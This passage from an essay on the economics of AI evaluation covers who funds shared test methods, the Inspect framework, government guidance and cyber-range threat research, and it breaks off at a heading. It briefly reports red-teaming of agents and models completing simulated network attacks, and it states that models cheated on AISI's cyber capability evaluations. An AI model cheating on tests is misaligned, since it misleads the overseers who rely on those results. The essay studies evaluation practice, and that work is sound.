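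The equations don't specify how the weights enter a firm's score, so the proposition is less fully derived than Proposition 4. The missing step is easy to supply if the score is a weighted average. Suppose a model scores 90 on refusing harmful requests and 50 on resisting manipulation. With equal weights, its overall score is 70. Doubling the first weight raises this to about 77, and dropping the manipulation test raises it to 90. Esposito and Zhang suspect that choosing the items matters more in practice than setting the weights. A firm can help decide which abilities a test covers, which failures it leaves out and when to retire an unfavourable item.

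A developer that hires an evaluator can influence the test without meaning to rig it, because the two have to agree on what to test. The developer may have a sensible reason for every request and still end up with a test that suits its model. Esposito and Zhang describe the result as a "dual market failure", with too few independent benchmarks and too many flattering ones. Heavy private spending on evaluation therefore doesn't prove that there is enough useful evaluation.

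Proposition 5 also poses a problem for anyone who wants test results to have legal force. A developer has more reason to influence a test that decides whether it may release a model than one whose results only appear in a report. This would be true of a test run by a state institute too, particularly if the institute relied on developers for access to their models. For this reason, Esposito and Zhang want public evaluation bodies to be independent by law.

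Neither proposition compares a firm with a government. The planner in Proposition 4 knows the value of every investment and pursues only the public good, which makes it a useful benchmark but a poor description of a real ministry. The paper's policy section nevertheless recommends not only public funding but also founding or expanding publicly funded evaluation institutes. Recommending such institutes requires evidence about how they behave, which the model does not provide.

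Arrow was more cautious. He concluded that the government or another body not driven by profit should finance research, but he thought it would struggle to decide how much to spend and how to get value for it. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch, who argued that governments tend to avoid risky projects and centralise too much. Nelson admits that his early work and Arrow's analysed research mainly in terms of market failure, which he now considers at best an incomplete explanation of why public research exists. But he also preferred universities and public laboratories because he thought they were more likely than companies to make their findings fully public. The American centre that stopped publishing its evaluations is an exception.

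### Why a firm might invest and publish anyway

The theory would once have predicted very little open-source software. Yet programmers and companies spend time and money on code that anyone, including their competitors, can use for free. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) argues that ordinary labour economics explains much of this, especially through career concerns, meaning that people do good work in public partly because future employers can see it.

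An evaluator can benefit from publishing its methods. Developers choosing a tester can read them and judge its competence, which avoids part of Arrow's problem with selling knowledge. Researchers who want to publish under their own names will be more eager to join. Officials who need to cite a method in guidance may choose one they can inspect, and its inventors will then be the obvious people to hire for difficult cases.

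The firm can also give away the method and sell the work of applying it, since a test still needs skilled staff, secure computers, private questions and someone accountable for the result. If publishing the method leads more developers to have their models tested, the firm may earn more than it would by keeping the method to itself, even though it has to share the larger market with competitors.

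These benefits raise α, the share that a publishing firm can keep. In the example, the firm made a profit of 16 through secrecy. It would make 100α² by publishing, so it would publish once α exceeded 0.4. If reputation and new business raised α to 0.6, the firm would invest 36 and society would gain 84, up from 51, without any public money. The remaining loss of 16 might be smaller than the waste in a badly run government programme.

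Publishing methods to win business only works if clients can recognise a good method and want one. A developer that merely needs a certificate has no reason to pay extra for the firm with the best research. The publishing firm must also be better placed than its rivals to sell the related services, or they will take the business it has created. Firms gain little reputation from work that outsiders can't see, such as a classified threat model or anything a contract keeps secret. They probably also gain more from a new benchmark than from the dull work of replacing worn-out test items in an old one.

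The online essay *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* offers a different reply: private firms do more than governments to supply research, even though so much of the benefit goes to others, because owners can sell their companies. Even someone about to retire has a reason to fund research that will pay off in ten years, because the sale price reflects the firm's prospects. This weakens Nelson's worry about long delays, and it fits a field where investors have put $80 million into a company with annual revenue in the millions. But a buyer will pay only for income that the firm can expect to receive. Benefits that go to rival evaluators or to the public add nothing to the price, however patient the investors are.

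### Competition under rules set by the state

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, propose changing the market itself. Governments would license private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. Firms that a government wants to regulate would have to buy services from one of them. The government would set the outcomes the private regulators must achieve and leave the methods to them. Hadfield and Clark hope this market would attract money and talented people to inventing better ways to regulate.

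Such a market would address several causes of underinvestment. Developers would have to buy the service, so evaluators would no longer depend on their goodwill to survive. The state could set outcomes that cover harm to outsiders, which would create buyers for tests that currently have none. A regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the required outcome could win business from its rivals and keep much of the gain. Arrow's analysis gives some support for relying on competition. He found that an inventor who can charge royalties to a competitive industry has more to gain from an invention than a monopolist does, because the invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns.

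In their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, meaning how far they achieve public goals. The government sets the required level of quality. The scheme therefore rewards firms for meeting that standard more cheaply but gives them no direct reward for exceeding it. The government could get better tests by raising the standard, but officials would first need to know that a higher standard was possible. Competitors would still have a reason to keep money-saving methods secret. The government could make disclosure a condition of the licence, but that would weaken the reward for inventing such methods.

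Hadfield and Clark state two further conditions. Governments need the expertise to judge what the private regulators achieve, and the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic. If only two or three organisations could do the work, a government might not dare to revoke a licence. The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 does not create a market of this kind, because it is voluntary.

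Judging outcomes is relatively easy in one of their examples. A government could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit and check whether banks under each private regulator meet it. It's much harder to check a target such as keeping the chance that a model helps someone cause mass deaths below a certain level, because officials can't wait for deaths to occur. They would have to judge from indirect evidence, for instance by giving each regulator a model with a planted flaw and seeing whether its tests find it. Planting a realistic flaw takes a threat model, and interpreting a failure to find it takes a good understanding of elicitation. A government that left all evaluation methodology to the licensed firms would have to rely on them to tell it whether they were doing their job.

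## What shared methods have evaluators released, and who paid for them?

If the economic argument is right, we should expect commercial evaluators to release few reusable methods, and most shared methods to come from governments and charities. When firms do publish, we should expect them to favor work that attracts attention, such as a new benchmark, over maintaining an old one or testing for harms that no client pays to prevent. Evaluators have released enough software, guidance and test questions to check some of these predictions.

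### How Inspect works

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests. The package listing *Framework for large language model evaluations* lists Inspect under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code.

The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's software, divides an evaluation into three parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model. It may simply send the question, or it may be an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. The scorer marks the result, for example by looking for a particular phrase or asking a language model to judge.

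The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a short test of cybersecurity advice. One question is how to store passwords securely, and the target answer is to scramble them with a strong method such as Argon2 or bcrypt. The model is asked to reply in a few words. Since a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, a language model checks whether the reply matches the target. By default, the model under test does this check, so it grades its own answers unless the evaluator picks another grader. Inspect makes the test easy to run, but evaluators still have to notice defaults like this one.

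For a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver is an agent that reasons about the problem, runs a command, reads the output and repeats. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the evaluator's systems. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes between restrictions on the tools the model can use, its access to the host computer and its network connections. In the tutorial's example, the agent can submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages, and it passes if an answer contains the hidden flag. The evaluator can then read the logs, or have another model scan them for refusals and faulty set-ups that might explain a low score.

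Evaluators can change one of these parts and keep the rest. They can test a different model by changing one setting, and a firm can load secret questions without showing them to anyone, including AISI. AISI can therefore give the software away without exposing test items.

Apollo Research dropped its own evaluation software after trying Inspect for three months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect, made that platform open-source too, and contributes code to Inspect. These statements all come from AISI's own announcement, and AISI had reason to quote satisfied users, but Apollo's decision to give up software it had already paid for is better evidence than praise.

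A new firm still has to pay to run its tests. Running HELM, a Stanford test suite, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones, according to Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. The $38,000 doesn't include charges that Anthropic and Microsoft waived. The firm also needs expert staff, private test items and an idea of which threats to test for. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) expect wider use of Inspect to lower costs significantly for new assurance firms, provided the government keeps supporting it. That seems right for software engineering costs, but those may not be a new firm's largest expense.

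J.J. Allaire, who had founded the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical with AISI, according to Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now develops the software with AISI, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code. Because AISI had help from an experienced open-source developer and many volunteers, the public money it spent understates what the software would cost to build from scratch.

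### Government guidance and its gaps

In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed Inspect with its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the other systems an evaluator needs. It covers running tests, isolating untrusted code, managing connections to model providers, providing workspaces for researchers and hosting the largest open models. AISI notes that most teams build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. It shares its own methods and code only "where we can".

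American officials have concentrated on written guidance. In February NIST (2026) reported that CAISI had published draft best practices for automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and was asking for comments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, based its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) mainly on this draft. The document is a guide for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests.

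The network advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, check automatic graders against human judgement, and compare early results with published scores in case a hosting company is running a degraded version of the model. Like AISI, it recommends separate questions for tuning and testing. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with 2 to 5 questions, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the set and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final test.

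The split requires many questions. A benchmark of 200 might have only 50 left for the final score. If a model answered half of those correctly, the usual margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The network says the number of questions in each part matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep a much larger share for the final test. An evaluator with a small set of expensive expert questions must accept either weak tuning or an imprecise result.

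The network left out how to build an evaluation and interpret its results, as well as human uplift studies and tests of AI agents, safeguards and models' behavioral tendencies. Ten governments have therefore agreed on how to run the simpler tests, but their shared guidance doesn't yet cover most of the methods that frontier testing needs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

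Even for the tests it covers, the network doesn't know which steps an evaluator with little money can safely skip, or whether a version that uses less computing power is good enough. Small commercial evaluators are most likely to need these answers, but each has little reason to pay for research that all of them could use.

### Nonprofits and developers

The network refers evaluators who want to test agents to a protocol by METR, and those planning uplift studies to advice from RAND, an American research organisation. Both are nonprofits, so considering only state institutes and private firms leaves out two organisations that the governments' own document relies on.

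Donors have given some evaluators substantial budgets. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. Donors also support Transluce and its Docent tool.

Nonprofits have also begun to set professional standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the AEF-1 standard. They include METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and Meridian Labs, and none is a conventional company. The forum began in December 2025, before commercial firms had much of a presence in the field, so their absence doesn't show that they refused to help.

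Developers also create shared methods, though a developer's rivals may not trust its method until someone else controls it. Anthropic, for example, has handed Petri, a tool for testing model behaviour, to Meridian Labs. IT Brief UK reports that the aim was to keep Petri independent of any single AI company so that others would accept its results as neutral.

### What commercial evaluators have released

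Scale AI is the best counterexample to the prediction that private firms underprovide evaluation methods, because it is a commercial company that has published work on severe risks as well as on general ability. In an announcement, Scale listed four evaluation projects by its research lab. WMDP measures knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that could help attackers. BrowserArt stress-tests AI systems that browse the web, and MHJ uses human testers who probe a model over several turns of conversation. Humanity's Last Exam is a general reasoning benchmark that Scale created with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

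It is less clear who paid. Scale's announcement names its partner on Humanity's Last Exam but gives no budget or funding source for any of the four. Scale also sells training data, and a well-known benchmark can advertise that business to developers. Nelson would have expected a company with several products to do general research. Scale's releases aren't evidence that a firm that depends on evaluation fees could afford to do the same.

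Under the announced partnership, Scale and what was then the US AI Safety Institute planned to develop tests together, possibly of general abilities in mathematics, reasoning and coding. The government would help create the benchmarks, while Scale and other independent bodies would do the testing. Scale argued that governments would otherwise need their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. Scale had an interest in that conclusion because it stood to sell the tests. Inspect suggests that governments can at least share the cost of software.

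The specialist firms provide weaker evidence either way. Irregular sometimes publishes more about its tests than appears in a developer's system card, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. That helps readers understand a result but doesn't necessarily give them a test they can run. Irregular also works with the British government, so client fees may not have paid for everything it has learned. Gray Swan specialises in testing how well safeguards resist attack, and its most useful techniques may be the ones it has most reason to keep secret. Apollo now builds its tests on software that AISI paid for. Using public methods saves the company money, but that doesn't show how much it would contribute to them.

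The table compares twelve outputs by who paid for them and what outsiders can use.

| Output and maker | Who paid | What is open, and what is not | Subject | Known or intended users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect (AISI, now with Meridian Labs) | British government, with volunteer labour and some donations | Code under the MIT licence; AISI keeps its full testing methodology private | Any | METR, Apollo, other governments |
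| Engineering Playbook (AISI) | British government | Free guide, with code where AISI can share it | Testing infrastructure | Researchers and new evaluators |
| Inspect Evals (AISI, now run by Arcadia Impact) | AISI at first, later also donors | Open-source versions of more than 200 tests | Mostly general ability | AISI, METR, RAND, CAISI |
| Best-practice document (international network) | Member governments | Free guide; omits agents, safeguards and test design | Automated tests | Outside evaluators |
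| NIST AI 800-2 (NIST) | US government | Free draft | Automated benchmarks | The international network |
| Time-horizon method (METR) | Donors | Public analysis code and data; some tasks private | Length of tasks AI can complete | Anyone checking METR's estimates |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | OpenAI | 12 of 338 problems public; OpenAI has seen more | Mathematics | OpenAI and other developers |
| HELM (Stanford) | University project, with free access to some models | Open-source | General ability | Researchers comparing models |
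| Petri (Anthropic, now Meridian Labs) | Anthropic | Open-source | Model behaviour | Developers, researchers, governments |
| WMDP (Scale AI and partners) | Not stated by Scale | Public questions | Biology and hacking risks | Developers and researchers |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Scale AI, Center for AI Safety) | Not stated by Scale | Public questions, with some held back | General reasoning | Developers |
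| SWE-bench Pro (Scale AI) | Presumably Scale | Some tasks public | Software engineering | OpenAI and other developers |

Governments and nonprofits produced most of the software and written guidance. All three commercial entries are sets of test items from one company, which roughly matches the prediction that firms will favour work that gets them noticed. But these twelve well-known examples are not a random sample, and they leave out any method that a firm kept secret.

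A simpler explanation for the lack of commercial entries may also be that there are few commercial evaluators, even if those firms are as willing to publish as anyone else. Most private evaluation organisations were nonprofits when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

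The table can't show how much useful work was never done, because tests that no one designed leave no record. Nor can it show how much of that gap is due to market failure, a shortage of experts or lack of time. It also can't show what firms would have built without public provision. Apollo stopped developing its own software because AISI offered something better for free. That avoided duplication, but it also means that public spending is part of the reason private spending is low today.

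### Who keeps shared methods working?

Benchmarks need repairs as well as new questions. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can solve realistic software problems, and in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of its public tasks were broken. A broken task may reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. OpenAI has an interest in this estimate, because faulty tasks would excuse some of its models' failures. But it also has the engineers and the motive to check the tasks, which a small evaluator may lack.

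Charitable funding didn't prevent faults in benchmarks any more than commercial funding did. SWE-bench Pro alone might suggest that a commercial firm puts more effort into releasing benchmarks than maintaining them, but FrontierMath, which comes from the nonprofit Epoch, also needed extensive corrections. Epoch made them, which matters more to users than the original error rate.

The tools around Inspect also have trouble raising money for upkeep. The UK AI Security Institute launched Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, partly because evaluators lacked shared standards of measurement. Arcadia Impact, which now runs the collection, asked for $50,000 in its funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, to keep it going while looking for more varied funding. Arcadia named the British and American government institutes among the users. In another appeal, Manifund's *1 month full time contributing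 software to inspect*, a programmer asked for a further $10,000 for the next month's work. Meridian had already based some of its own packages on his code.

The sums are far smaller than the tens of millions that evaluators have raised from investors and donors. Each user can reasonably hope that another will pay, as in the earlier example of the eight evaluators. The users in these cases were mostly public bodies and nonprofits, so firms are not the only ones that free-ride on upkeep. Public money to create a method won't solve this problem unless someone also budgets for maintaining it.

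### What published assessments leave out

Evaluators may publish too little about a good method for anyone else to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that public reports often omit details another team would need to repeat a test, such as private prompts, the model version and access settings. Some system cards don't name the outside evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it. Leaving evaluators unnamed also makes it harder for them to win new clients through their published work.

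The survey covers practice up to the end of 2025. It draws on published research where possible and on its authors' experience elsewhere. Several of them worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they knew the field well but also had an interest in better access and more demand for auditing. The survey cites analyses suggesting that reporting had worsened over time. But it doesn't give the share of reports with missing details or compare commercial evaluators with nonprofits, so it can't show that profit is the cause.

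Confidentiality is a more likely cause in many cases, since nonprofits also often test unreleased models under restrictive contracts. Lack of time is another, because an evaluator with a few days to test a model may have little time left to describe the methods in full. More research money wouldn't remove either obstacle.

Evaluators have good reason to withhold some details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), they should explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, and techniques for breaking safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that some details are dangerous to publish, but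 argues that this explains only part of what is missing. It singles out AISI for publishing a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings.

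## Who pays for research into the threats that tests should cover?

Evaluators rarely publish substantive threat models, so readers can learn little from their reports about who decided which dangers to test for or who paid for that work. But public contracts show that the British government has bought several parts of this work from outside suppliers, apparently including much of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that AISI uses to test hacking ability.

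### How a threat becomes a task

A threat researcher lists the steps an actor would take to cause harm and looks for those where an AI model would help more than existing tools. Someone then builds a task to measure that help. Intelapp's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* reproduces a tender in which the British government asked suppliers for tests of abilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse over "non-AI baselines". Suppliers also had to justify their claim that the tests were comprehensive.

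In The Last Ones, the actor is an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network, and the harmful outcome is control of the whole network. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a member of AISI's cyber team, explains that the institute starts there because attackers have many ways of getting in and it wanted to know what a model could do next. Part of threat research is deciding where another test would teach people the most. The team had cut back its studies of spear phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to the victim) because it thought the existing evidence was good enough, though it still considered the danger real.

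Ghanem expected the tedious steps to be the informative ones, such as exploring an unfamiliar network, ignoring red herrings and using a discovery in one place to get into another. Capture-the-flag challenges rarely test these steps, partly because human players would find them boring. Most run on a single operating system, and every machine can connect to every other. AISI wanted several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and a coherent story, in which a document on one machine might reveal the layout of another.

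Companies already sold cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence, but AISI found none that quite suited it. The biggest market was for training people, and training ranges tend to steer the user towards one weakness. Some companies had designed theirs for older kinds of AI. According to Ghanem, the people with the skills to build better ones were mostly busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing.

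The American security company SpecterOps says in *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) that it helped build The Last Ones. The British government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2025), lists a £999,600 contract with "SpecOpsInc", apparently the same company, for realistic corporate networks in which to test AI agents. The notice doesn't name The Last Ones, and the money may have paid for other ranges too. For every task, the supplier had to provide a working solution, an automatic grader, a human baseline and an estimate of the expertise required. It also couldn't try the tasks on any model that logged them, because the logs might have exposed the tasks. The contract ran for about seven weeks in spring 2025.

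The finished range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Counting steps lets AISI distinguish a model that gets halfway from one that fails at the start. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

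The range has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the task doesn't test whether it can evade detection. That ability mattered a great deal in the threat model, and Ghanem had said it was probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The test couldn't establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

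AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The American and British institutes have also jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the range, and it finished once in ten attempts (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The range can therefore still separate weaker models from stronger ones. But AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the best models, and it is building harder ones with active defences. The threat model will stay relevant for longer than the range, because intruders who want to take over a network will still be a threat after models have solved one simulation of it.

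### Why this research is hard to sell

Evaluators can't easily charge for some findings of threat research. A developer that hires an evaluator usually has a question in mind, such as whether a new model is better at hacking than the last one. Threat research may show that the developer should have asked about something else, perhaps a danger to people who will never be its customers, or that a test the evaluator sells isn't worth running.

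Arrow's problem with selling information is particularly acute for threat models. A good one may fit into a few paragraphs, so an evaluator that explains it to a prospective client has given most of it away. A cyber range is easier to sell because a client who has heard it described still needs the machines, the solutions and the graders. Some inputs to threat research are also classified, so many firms couldn't do all of it even if they had a buyer.

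The British government has paid for some of this research. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) lists a contract worth between £298,000 and £900,000 for the AI company Faculty to support AISI's threat models of how attackers might get around safeguards. RAND Europe received £348,959 for methods of identifying and monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*.

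Larger sums went to work that combined threat research with testing, or to tests alone. The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities won £545,000 to design capture-the-flag tasks for the individual abilities that a cyberattack requires, according to a separate notice on Contracts Finder (2025). Its British arm also holds a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy, listed in Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. These contracts are good evidence that the state pays for threat research, but they can't show how much of it firms do at their own expense.

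### Which attacks security firms report

Nobody seems to have measured how the need for revenue affects evaluators' choice of AI threats. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity firms, which publish free reports on hacking campaigns and sell fuller reports and protection. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined whether the free reports neglect attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and campaign groups), which can seldom afford the firms' services.

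The study covered 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. The researchers coded each report by whether it discussed an attack on civil society and how prominently, and recorded the victims' countries and any government blamed.

| Treatment of civil society | Commercial reports | Share of 629 |
| --- | --- | --- |
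| Main focus | 22 | 3.5% |
| Secondary focus, with limited analysis | 30 | 4.8% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 4.8% |
| Any discussion | 82 | 13.0% |

Only eight commercial reports tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware, and two of those mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. Commercial reports attributed attacks on civil society to governments 40 times, and 35 of those attributions were to China, Russia or Iran. Independent researchers also found campaigns by Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, among others. They reported 12 cases in Africa, where the commercial reports covered only three, all in Egypt.

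These counts can't establish that 13 per cent is too low, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent centres can't supply that figure, since they seek out those attacks. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, the source of much of the comparison. Security firms may see less of what happens to people who don't use their products. Ability to pay would then still affect what the firms report, even if nobody chose to leave a victim out.

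The case studies are more persuasive. One concerns APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21 per cent of targets in a campaign that Citizen Lab investigated and 36 per cent in one that the security firm SecureWorks investigated. It was the second-largest group of targets both times, yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mention it. Another concerns Tropic Trooper, a group that attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. None of the five commercial reports on Tropic Trooper mentioned activists, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence. Maschmeyer and his co-authors don't regard any of this as conclusive proof of bias.

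They argue that a campaign gets into a public report if its methods are novel, its victims prominent and its perpetrators notorious. Commercial AI evaluators may make similar choices, publicising a famous model's unprecedented feat and neglecting cheap scams against poor people. But state institutes also choose which threats to cover. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, recalls in an interview (Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025), *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*) that its early mandate focused on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI that helps to develop other AI. She also counts frequent, minor harms as risks.

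Proposed remedies differ. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive that taxpayer-funded bodies should fill the gap if society finds the firms' coverage insufficient. *A tale of two cybers* rejects a government-led solution because state security agencies are the main threat to civil society, and calls for independent research funded by foundations. That objection would apply to research on how governments might use AI to watch their critics. It is much weaker for research on pandemics or attacks on power grids, where governments have good reason to want the answers.

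### Threat research as advertising

The same study provides evidence that firms will pay for threat research and give it away. Commercial firms published almost nine times as many reports as the independent centres. Customers can't easily measure how well a security firm protects them, so firms demonstrate their skill by publishing analyses of impressive attacks. The reports are marketing, but other firms, officials and academics can still use them.

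SpecterOps (2026) says that some of the people who went on to build the company had worked on or around PowerView, a tool for finding privileged users and mapping relationships in a Windows network. Publishing it let defenders reproduce the techniques and work out how to detect them. PowerView also led to BloodHound, a free tool that now has a paid version. SpecterOps has an interest in presenting its past this way, but giving the research away didn't stop it from building a business.

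Evaluators have some of the same motive, since their clients also struggle to judge the quality of what they buy. But a security firm usually exposes a criminal or a foreign government, and a frightened reader may become a customer. An evaluator's most alarming discovery may be about the developer that pays it. I therefore expect evaluators to advertise with research on general dangers, or on freely downloadable models whose makers aren't clients, and to say less about threats they find while working for a developer.

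Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, a non-state evaluator, already offers an open alternative to AISI's ranges, a set of simulated networks presented in *AgentCyberRange* (2026). The tasks include getting past a computer's defences, which The Last Ones doesn't test. Nuwa's example shows that organisations other than state institutes will produce and share realistic threat tests. It doesn't prove that testing fees would cover the cost, because Nuwa has a backer, Whitzard.

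### The catalogues everyone uses

Much of the security industry relies on two free catalogues from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that the people who find it, fix it or install the fix know they mean the same flaw. ATT&CK describes techniques real attackers have used and groups them by purpose, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. Test designers can use it to see which parts of an attack their tasks leave out. The training company Hack The Box offers it as a yardstick for the AI range it sells, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

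The American government pays MITRE to run the CVE list, though companies contribute many of the entries. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board that this funding would expire the next day. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last minute, reportedly for eleven months, and some board members announced a foundation that could make the list less dependent on a single government. ATT&CK depends less directly on the state. It began as a MITRE research project, and companies also support its development.

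Companies around the world had used CVE for 25 years without arranging to pay for it, as the free-rider argument would predict. The money didn't run out, so we don't know whether they would have paid if it had. The scare also showed the risk of depending on one public contract, whose expiry nearly interrupted a service that other countries use too. A shared catalogue of AI threat models would probably also need a public funder, and preferably more than one.

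### Commissioning tests before a crisis

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the American government should name the highest-risk domains and commission tests for them before emergencies arise. Outside evaluators would build and run the tests, developers would provide early access to their models, and government agencies would contribute expertise and interpret the results. Scale wrote this after Anthropic had given only selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Scale objects to private companies deciding who gets time to prepare.

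The history of The Last Ones supports commissioning. Companies had built ranges before, but AISI got one suited to its question only through a government contract. Since then, SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* has offered dozens of ready-made scenarios to governments and AI companies, with a message of thanks from AISI as a testimonial. Hack The Box also won a British contract, worth £590,500, for ranges that simulate critical infrastructure (Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*). Both companies already had relevant skills and might have entered this market anyway, but a government that specifies what it wants at least gives them a first customer.

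Scale is already a partner of the American institute and mentions similar work with South Korea and the UK, so it would be an obvious candidate for the contracts it recommends. It also writes that its plan "only works if the government starts defining what it needs to know", which in effect concedes that the market won't start the work unprompted. But this concession doesn't hurt Scale, because a firm seeking public contracts benefits if officials believe nobody else will pay.

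Parties with less financial interest also see a shortage. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from developers, state institutes, universities and civil society. It lists better threat models and harder hacking tests among the most urgent research priorities. Many contributors would welcome more research money, but most don't sell evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours a private auditing industry, recommends that philanthropists, governments and developers fund research on more demanding audits. Its contributors evidently don't expect audit fees alone to pay for this research.

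However, naming a domain such as biosecurity is only the start of threat research. Someone still has to decide which actor to worry about and which step to measure. If the government leaves those choices to a contractor, the contractor has a reason to pick threats that suit the tests it already sells. Commissioned tests will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. AISI sets aside time for its experts to explore new models without a fixed task, because models improve quickly and unevenly. A government that relied on contractors would also need to pay for this kind of exploration, without knowing in advance what it would get.

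## Do null results, failed methods and testing accidents get published?

Exploring a new model without a fixed task will often turn up nothing. Reporting that would save other evaluators from repeating the search, but the report's author would capture little of that benefit.

A negative result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the method failed to measure it. The test may be faulty, for example because its answer key is wrong. A test can also cause harm, as several hacking tests did in 2026.

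*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. A failed attempt proves much less, because it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a better tester would have succeeded. A null result is therefore useful only if the evaluator also reports how hard they tried to get the model to succeed.

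| What happened | Who gains from publication | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacked the ability | A developer that wants to show its model is safe; officials, who can look elsewhere | An evaluator that needs attention; a developer that wants its model to look powerful |
| The method failed to measure the ability | Other evaluators, who can avoid the method | The evaluator that sold it; developers that relied on its reassuring results |
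| The test was faulty | Anyone using the test; developers whose models it marked down unfairly | The test's maker; developers whose models it flattered |
| The test caused harm | The victims; evaluators running similar tests | The evaluator and the developer, who may face lawsuits |

Some evaluators do publish the limits of their own methods. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that capping the computing power an AI agent can use changes both its measured ability and how fast frontier AI seems to be improving. In a related study with Irregular, a commercial evaluator, it found that testers must give recent models large budgets to see what they can do. Irregular has therefore helped publish a finding that low-budget tests can mislead, although that finding also gives clients a reason to pay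 for longer tests.

Outsiders can expose faults in a public test without its maker's help, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro, but only the owner of a private test can disclose its faults.

### What selective publication does

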